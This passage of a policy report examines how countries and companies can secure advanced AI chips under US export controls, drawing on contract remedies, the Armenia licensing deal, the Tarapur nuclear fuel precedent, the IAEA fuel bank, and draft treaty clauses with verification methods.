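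Even a final victory would not compensate the Malaysian company for its losses. If the United States refused to comply, Malaysia could get permission to raise tariffs on American goods, which would also raise prices for Malaysian buyers.

### Claiming money from the seller

Disputes over large international contracts often go to arbitration, a private hearing before people the parties choose. Under the 1958 New York Convention, courts in more than 170 countries will enforce the arbitrators' decision. An arbitrator cannot make BIS grant a licence or make the seller ship without one, so the buyer can realistically recover only money.

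Suppose BIS refuses the licence for the buyer that ordered 10,000 H200s for $300 million and paid a $150 million deposit. If the buyer finds replacements for $36,000 each instead of $30,000, they cost an extra $60 million.

| Why the sale failed and what the contract provides | Deposit recovered | Replacement cost recovered |
|---|---|---|
| BIS refused although the seller made a proper application; deposit refundable | $150 million | $0 |
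| The same, with a valid no-refund clause | $0 | $0 |
| The seller promised outright to obtain the licence | $150 million | $60 million |
| The seller caused the refusal by giving BIS false information | $150 million | $60 million |
| The same, but the contract excludes the cost of substitutes | $150 million | $0 |

The buyer may also recover interest. The United Nations convention on international sales, which covers many contracts between American and Singaporean companies, requires a seller that refunds the price to pay interest on it. But sellers often exclude the convention from their contracts.

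The buyer will find it difficult to prove that the seller caused the licence refusal, because it may never have seen the application. A large case can also take two years or more. The buyer might get its money back, but its data centre would need chips in the meantime.

### The Affiliates Rule and China's rare earths

China gained more by threatening American supplies than by going to the WTO. On 29 September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. BIS added their shares together, so the rule would have covered a Singaporean company owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another.

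Ten days later China expanded its controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. Foreign companies would need a Chinese permit to export certain items from one foreign country to another, under a notice from China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM, 2025). The controls covered goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*. China was claiming much the same authority over foreign factories as the United States claims over chips made in Taiwan.

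President Trump threatened a 100% import duty and a ban on exports of critical software. After he met President Xi Jinping in South Korea at the end of October, the two governments suspended their new restrictions for a year. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes this as an exchange of one suspension for the other.

| Restriction | Suspension began | Original end | New end |
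|---|---|---|---|
| US Affiliates Rule | 10 November 2025 | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's October 2025 rare-earth controls | 7 November 2025 | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | 9 November 2025 | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |

When the year ended, both governments kept their restrictions suspended. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced a two-month extension of the trade truce on 23 September 2026, but The National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) noted that BIS had not confirmed that the extension covered the Affiliates Rule. BIS published the extension of the rule's suspension on 9 November, one day before the rule was due to return. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) explains that the rule will return after 10 January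 unless BIS acts again.

The suspension was a limited gain for Chinese companies. BIS estimated in the Federal Register that it would mean 245 fewer licence applications over the year, though that figure leaves out sales that companies would have abandoned without applying. The exchange did not include Nvidia's best chips, which Trump still refused to sell to China. China kept the licensing system it introduced for seven rare earths in April 2025 and its ban on exports to American military users.

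The truce did not prevent new restrictions either. BIS issued its rule on remote access to chips a week after extending the suspension. China's foreign ministry had warned of possible countermeasures, according to BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*, but on 24 November China extended the suspension of its export ban on gallium and the other minerals. The next day the United States announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, as Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports. China may be saving its strongest threat for a dispute it cares about more, or it may fear US retaliation.

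### Replacing American chips

China has gone furthest in replacing American chips. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to almost zero by November 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. But DeepSeek's reported shortage of Huawei chips and the high price of H200s on China's unofficial market suggest that many buyers did not get as many chips as they needed.

A buyer elsewhere would have to compete with these Chinese customers for Huawei's output. Buying from Huawei could also put the buyer's American supplies at risk. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break US export rules, and G42 had to remove Chinese equipment as part of its deal with Microsoft. Making chips at home would take most countries far too long. A leading-edge factory also costs $20 billion or more, and its owner would still need lithography machines from ASML.

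Ordering from both Nvidia and AMD is more practical. It protects the buyer if one company runs short or gives priority to a larger customer, though engineers have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips to run on AMD's. It does not help if BIS refuses a licence, because both companies need one.

A stock of spare chips can keep an existing data centre running. An owner of 10,000 H200s would need about 1,500 spares to stay at full capacity for three years if 5% of the chips failed each year. At $30,000 each, the spares would cost $45 million, or 15% of the price of the original order. Storing chips for a future expansion makes less sense because they become outdated; the B200, for example, has more than twice the H200's TPP.

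Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, save a buyer much of the computing power it would need for training. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. Eight H200 chips have 1,128 gigabytes in total and cost about $240,000, so a single server could hold the model. Serving millions of users would take many more servers, so open-weight models save little of the computing power needed for inference.

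A downloaded model also keeps working if relations with its developer's government break down, whereas Legion lost access to Fable 5 in a day. But the developer of a downloaded model can stop publishing new versions, and the buyer would then gradually fall behind.

### How Armenia got its chips

Few countries could threaten the United States as China did. Armenia, which has about 3 million people, got its chips by cooperating on something else that Washington wanted.

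In late 2023 the Biden administration began requiring licences for AI chips going to Armenia and more than 40 other countries. Armenia belongs to a customs union led by Russia, and American officials feared that Russia would obtain US technology through it. Capital's *Cipurile Nvidia, la baza unui acord pentru pace* reports that Armenia had already tightened its controls on electronics exports to Russia but failed to get off the list. In 2024, after more than six months of talks, a state university project obtained licences for 64 H100 chips. The project then needed more than a year to get the system running because Armenia had little experience building data centres.

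Firebird, a San Francisco start-up with Armenian founders, and its partners applied for a much larger order in early 2025, according to ServerNews' *Firebird готовится превратить Армению в американский ИИ-хаб*. That August, Armenia and Azerbaijan reached a preliminary peace agreement brokered by Trump, and Armenia signed a memorandum on chips and AI with the United States. The licence followed in November. Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan had asked Trump to approve it quickly, presenting the request as part of the peace deal, according to The Armenian Mirror-Spectator's *Nvidia Chip Transfer Approved, Major AI Project 'Confidently' Moving Forward* (2025).

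The chip approvals were probably tied more closely to the peace agreement than they first appeared to be. Constantin (2026), in *The US paid for a peace deal in Nvidia chips*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that US negotiators offered wider chip approvals to help secure the agreement. The Journal's sources were people involved in the talks, and the White House did not respond to a request for comment.

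Firebird (2026) announced a licence for another 41,000 GB300s in February, during Vice President JD Vance's visit to Armenia. The data centre opened in August with 6,144 B200s, according to The Next Web's *Armenia just opened the region's biggest AI factory* (2026). These were about 12% of the roughly 50,000 chips planned for the first two phases, but their combined TPP equalled that of about 14,000 H100s, more than 200 times the university's allocation.

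Firebird plans to sell 80% of this computing power to American companies operating in the region and reserves the other 20% for users in Armenia, according to OC Media, citing Bloomberg. The Armenian government will buy $25 million of computing power from Firebird over five years for start-ups and researchers, according to the Ministry of High-Tech Industry's *$25 million investment to boost AI innovations in Armenia* (2026). That averages $5 million a year, which would rent about 285 H200 chips around the clock at an assumed $2 an hour each.

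Other small countries would find this hard to copy, since few have a conflict that an American president wants to help settle. Armenia's position is not fully secure, because the peace treaty was still unsigned in September 2026 and Firebird will probably need further licences to reach its target of more than 70,000 chips by the end of 2027.

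## Could a treaty guarantee access to compute?

Armenia got its chips through a political deal, which a later US administration could abandon without breaking a treaty. A treaty would make the supplier's promise a legal duty. No treaty of this kind appears to exist for AI chips, but the United States once made such a promise for nuclear fuel.

### The reactor at Tarapur

In August 1963 the United States and India signed an agreement on a nuclear power station India planned to build at Tarapur, north of Bombay. The agreement, published in the United Nations' *Recueil des Traités* (1964), is much firmer than recent AI agreements. The US government's Atomic Energy Commission had to sell India all the enriched uranium the station needed, up to 14,500 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that reactors burn. India had to run the station on American fuel alone, use it peacefully and accept inspections.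 American licensing rules applied to equipment exported under the agreement, but the article imposing them did not cover the fuel.

The Tarapur agreement was to last 30 years, but in May 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive. The plutonium came from a different reactor, which Canada had supplied and which used American heavy water. Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. After a grace period, the act allowed a country without recognised nuclear-weapon status to buy American fuel only if it opened all its nuclear facilities to international inspection. India accepted inspections at Tarapur but refused them at several facilities it had built itself.

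US officials disagreed about whether the grace period covered two Indian orders, for about 38 tons of fuel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to license either export in May 1980, and President Carter overruled it in June. The U.S. Senate's *The Issue of Whether to Ship Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980) records the arguments. Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, said India had kept its side of the 1963 agreement. He warned that the United States could lose its veto over what India did with the spent fuel if it stopped supplying fuel. Henry Rowen, a Stanford professor, thought this amounted to blackmail, because the spent fuel contained more than 1,000 kg of plutonium.

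Congress let Carter's decision stand, but only one of the two shipments had arrived by April 1981. India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, argued that a 1978 law could not change a 1963 agreement. According to *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement* (1981), a record of the Lok Sabha, India's lower house, American negotiators replied that they had to follow their own law and suggested ending the agreement amicably.

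In July 1982 the United States proposed that France supply the fuel instead, on the 1963 terms. France then asked for safeguards to continue after 1993, and Rao rejected the condition, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant* (1982). France and India settled that November, hours before the French president visited India, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *France, India negotiate arms and trade deals*. French fuel arrived in May 1983. Ten years later France decided to stop supplying it when the arrangement ended, Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993) reports.

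The binding agreement probably helped India, since it gave the United States a reason to find another supplier instead of abandoning the deal, but it did not make the United States deliver. In American courts, a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty, even if that puts the country in breach of international law. India also had an unusual bargaining position because of the plutonium in its spent fuel.

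### The right to nuclear energy

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 covers far more countries than the Tarapur agreement but promises each of them much less. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as a country obeys the treaty's rules against spreading nuclear weapons. It also commits members to help one another with equipment, materials and information. It does not oblige any country to sell a specific amount of fuel, so a country with a right to run a reactor still has to find a seller.

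Countries that export nuclear technology coordinate their policies through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which they formed after India's 1974 nuclear test. Its guidelines are not legally binding, and each government issues its own licences. The group had a rule against supplying countries outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India has never joined. According to NTI, an American research organisation on nuclear security, the group waived the rule for India in 2008 after a US diplomatic campaign.

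That year the United States and India also brought into force a new nuclear agreement, which seems to have been written with Tarapur in mind. Under the text in the U.S. Department of State's *U.S and India Release Text of 123 Agreement* (2007), the United States would support an Indian fuel reserve and, if supplies failed, help to gather other suppliers, such as Russia, France and the United Kingdom, to restore them. But President Bush told Congress that these were political commitments, which the agreement did not make legally binding, according to the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (2008). A buyer therefore has to check whether each promise is legally binding, even when the agreement as a whole is.

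Britain proposed another kind of guarantee in 2011, set out in the IAEA's *Communication dated 19 May 2011 received from the Resident Representative* (2011). The supplier's government would promise not to revoke an export licence unless its international obligations or "published export licensing standards" required it. Because those standards include domestic law, the United States could have signed this agreement, passed the 1978 act and still stopped the fuel for Tarapur.

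### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, keeps a bank of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. The agency says this could power a large city for three years. Its Board of Governors approved the bank in 2010, and it opened in 2019.

The bank is a last resort for countries that cannot buy fuel in any other way. The agency's Director General decides whether to release the uranium, using criteria that the Board approved and the IAEA publishes:

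- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply to a nuclear power plant.
- The country cannot get fuel on the market, from another government or by any other means.
- The IAEA's latest inspection report found that the country had not diverted any declared nuclear material.
- The Board is not considering any problem with inspections there.
- The country has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which would cover the fuel.

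The country must pay the full cost of restocking the bank. It may not enrich the uranium further, reprocess it or send it abroad unless the IAEA agrees.

NTI considers this an assurance of supply because a neutral official applies known criteria. Exporting governments still have some influence because they sit on the Board and can raise a problem with inspections. India would not have qualified in 1980 because it refused inspections at some of its facilities.

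When the Board approved the fuel bank, John Ritch, head of the World Nuclear Association, doubted that anyone would need it. World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank* quotes him as saying that nobody had explained why governments would refuse fuel to a country that kept its commitments, but then supply it through the IAEA. One answer is that governments can change their minds, and a supplier that falls out with a buyer has much less power to withhold uranium that is already in Kazakhstan.

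### How chips differ from uranium

A bank of chips would lose its value much faster than a bank of uranium. Uranium can be stored for decades, but if leading developers kept quadrupling their computing power every year, a fixed stock of chips would be a sixteenth as large relative to theirs after two years.

Chips also stay useful for years after delivery, whereas a reactor uses up its fuel. A nuclear supplier that catches a buyer cheating can withhold the next load of fuel, but a chip supplier has less leverage because the buyer can keep using the chips it already has. The chip supplier therefore has more reason to settle its doubts before delivery and less reason to promise automatic deliveries.

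Inspectors would also have to check both where the chips are and who uses them, because someone on another continent can use them remotely. Fuel inside the Tarapur reactor, by contrast, could generate electricity only there.

In 1963 the US government itself sold the uranium. Today it can license a sale of chips, but Nvidia decides whether to fill the order. Another country couldn't easily step in, as France did with uranium, because US export rules cover practically every advanced AI chip made outside China.

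### Proposals for an international regime

Several proposals borrow from nuclear diplomacy. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) takes its name from President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, in which he offered to share the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology. Under the proposal, the United States and its allies would regulate their own advanced AI, share its benefits with other countries and use export controls to stop outsiders from undermining the arrangement. Those benefits could include access to AI models, so a member would not necessarily receive more chips.

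*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. The paper also suggests that the United States and its allies carry out the largest training runs jointly, in partnership with companies.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a way to halt dangerous training. Governments would set a limit on the computing power used for training, track chips through a global register and build limits into the hardware. An expert panel could revise the training limit as training methods became more efficient.

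The table adds a reserve of computing power modelled on the fuel bank, as an illustration.

| Proposal | What a recipient gains | What it has to accept | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | A share of AI's benefits | Regulation of its own AI developers; cooperation on export controls | Member governments |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Permission to import advanced chips | Certification of its AI regulation | The certifying agency, then exporters |
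| Allied partnership | A part in shared training runs | The partners' terms | The United States and its allies |
| Compute Pause Button | Protection from other countries' dangerous training | Registration, customer checks and hardware limits | Regulators |
| Compute reserve | Temporary use of shared chips when supply fails | Inspections and payment | A neutral agency |

For a buyer, the Secure Chips Agreement is a little like the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Certification would remove one of the seller's reasons to refuse a sale, but the seller could still send its chips elsewhere. The pause button would mainly help a country that fears other countries' AI more than it wants chips of its own. Of the three, only the reserve is mainly meant to keep a buyer supplied.

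### Six clauses that would create a duty

Suppose Malaysia and the United States wanted to give the Malaysian company and others like it a dependable supply. Their treaty might contain these clauses:

1. From 2028 to 2032, the United States shall license chips with a combined TPP of at least 316 million each year for approved Malaysian buyers, half of it by 30 June.
2. The United States may refuse or suspend a licence only if the buyer has diverted chips, served a prohibited user or blocked an inspection. Later national laws may not add grounds.
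3. The United States shall decide every application within 90 days, without pauses. If it misses the deadline, the licence counts as granted.
4. Either government may take a dispute to three independent arbitrators, who shall rule within 60 days. Both governments shall obey the ruling.
5. The two governments shall keep 5,000 chips in a third country. A buyer whose delivery is late may use them over a network.
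6. If the United States causes a delay by breaking the treaty, it shall pay what it would cost to rent the missing computing power.

The quantity in the first clause equals 20,000 H200s, or about 5,850 of Nvidia's newer B300s. Because it is measured in TPP, the United States would not have to license more computing power each time Nvidia released a faster chip. But Malaysia would fall behind if demand grew quickly, so it might prefer a percentage of American purchases to a fixed amount. The clause promises only licences. To guarantee delivery, the US government would have to buy the chips itself or make Nvidia give the order priority, and it would probably need new powers or money from Congress.

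A closed list of grounds for refusal would have given India a stronger case in 1978, but it is also the clause most likely to stop the United States from reacting to a new threat. If researchers discovered in 2029 how to design a biological weapon with an AI model that runs on a few hundred H200s, the United States would surely want to stop the next shipment to the Malaysian buyer, even though the buyer had done nothing on the list. The treaty could allow an emergency suspension of 60 days, after which the United States would have to persuade the arbitrators or resume supply. Without a time limit, the United States could use this exception to avoid the whole clause.

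The 2007 agreement with India is more flexible. Either country can end it with a year's notice, and can stop cooperating sooner if it decides that consultations have failed. The two governments agreed to consider whether a "changed security environment" had led either country to do so.

A deadline would be easier for the United States to accept, since its own rules already set one of 90 days. But if late applications were approved automatically, officials running out of time might refuse doubtful ones to be safe, leaving the buyer worse off than if it had waited. It would be better to send late cases to the arbitrators. The 2007 agreement, which is milder still, lets a government ask for an explanation if the other side can't process an application within two months, and for talks within 30 days if the delay exceeds four months.

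The United States would probably resist the arbitrators most, because it insists that each country must judge its own security interests. It might also have to show them secret intelligence. Arbitrators with American security clearances could read it, but Malaysia might not trust people the United States had vetted. Neither the 2007 agreement nor the British model of 2011 requires an independent judge. Both rely on negotiation, although the British model lets the parties choose another procedure.

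The reserve would suit the supplier better because a neutral operator would keep the chips and could end a user's access within minutes. At $30,000 each, 5,000 H200s would cost $150 million, or $30 million a year if they lasted five years, excluding electricity and staff. Between emergencies, the operator could rent them to customers who agreed to leave at short notice. Renting out every chip all year at $2 an hour each would bring in about $88 million. The United States would also have to promise not to block the reserve's use under its export rules, which since November 2026 have covered some chips already installed abroad.

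The last clause would make a breach more expensive while leaving the United States free to act. At the same rent, the missing 20,000 chips would cost it about $29 million a month. It would readily pay that to avoid a serious threat, but perhaps less readily to win a dispute over food standards. The money would help the buyer only if someone had computing power to rent out, so the treaty could also let the buyer turn to other suppliers without losing its future American licences.

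### What inspectors would have to check

A buyer can easily see whether its chips have arrived, but it is harder for the supplier to check that the buyer keeps its promises, especially if the buyer's government might help it cheat.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how governments such as those of the United States and China could check each other's compliance with such agreements. It considers three things that an agreement might require governments to prove: where their chips are, that the chips are not being used for a large training run, and that the AI model they submit for safety tests is the one they use.

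Inspectors could start checking chip locations now with visits and cameras, but remote checks would first need better protection for the secret key inside each chip. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. Developers are getting better at training one model across many sites, so a forbidden project might not need a single large building.

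A data centre could keep a register of what its chips do, and inspectors could rule out a large, forbidden training run by verifying enough of the register to show that the unverified chip time was too little for one. The Malaysian company's 20,000 H200s provide 43.2 million chip-hours in 90 days. At 40% of peak speed, a run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 7 million chip-hours, or 16% of the total. Inspectors would therefore have to verify at least 84% of the chip-hours to rule out such a run within that period.

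They could check the register by repeating some of the declared work in another data centre, but both governments would have to trust that data centre with commercial and military secrets. Scher and Thiergart think this would be hard to achieve.

A simpler method is to limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. They could still run models that answer users' questions, because sending text takes little bandwidth, but they could not efficiently join thousands of other chips to train a model. A group of 128 H200s working alone at 40% of peak speed would need more than six years to perform 10²⁵ operations. Inspectors would need to see the cables and equipment, but not the customers' programs.

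For the safety tests, both governments could approve the test program and run it in a protected part of a chip, where neither could read the other's data. Nvidia's chips already offer a version of this, though it may not withstand an attack by a determined state. Interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers could help with all three tasks.

Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably verify many kinds of agreement, even soon, if they were willing to let inspectors in. Most of the technical methods still need years of development. A supply treaty with Malaysia could begin with less verification, since the United States mainly wants to know where the chips are and who uses them.

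### Where governments stood in late 2026

None of the AI agreements the United States had announced with other governments by late 2026 appeared to contain all six clauses, or even a binding quantity with a delivery date. Even the UAE's exemptions were in a US regulation that Washington could rewrite. Malaysia and Singapore were still discussing the details of the November rule with American officials.

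A full supply treaty would also need the consent of two-thirds of the US Senate, at a time when many members of Congress wanted tighter chip controls. A buyer's government might more easily obtain modest procedural promises like those India obtained in 2007. The United States could still refuse, but the buyer would find out sooner that it needed another plan.
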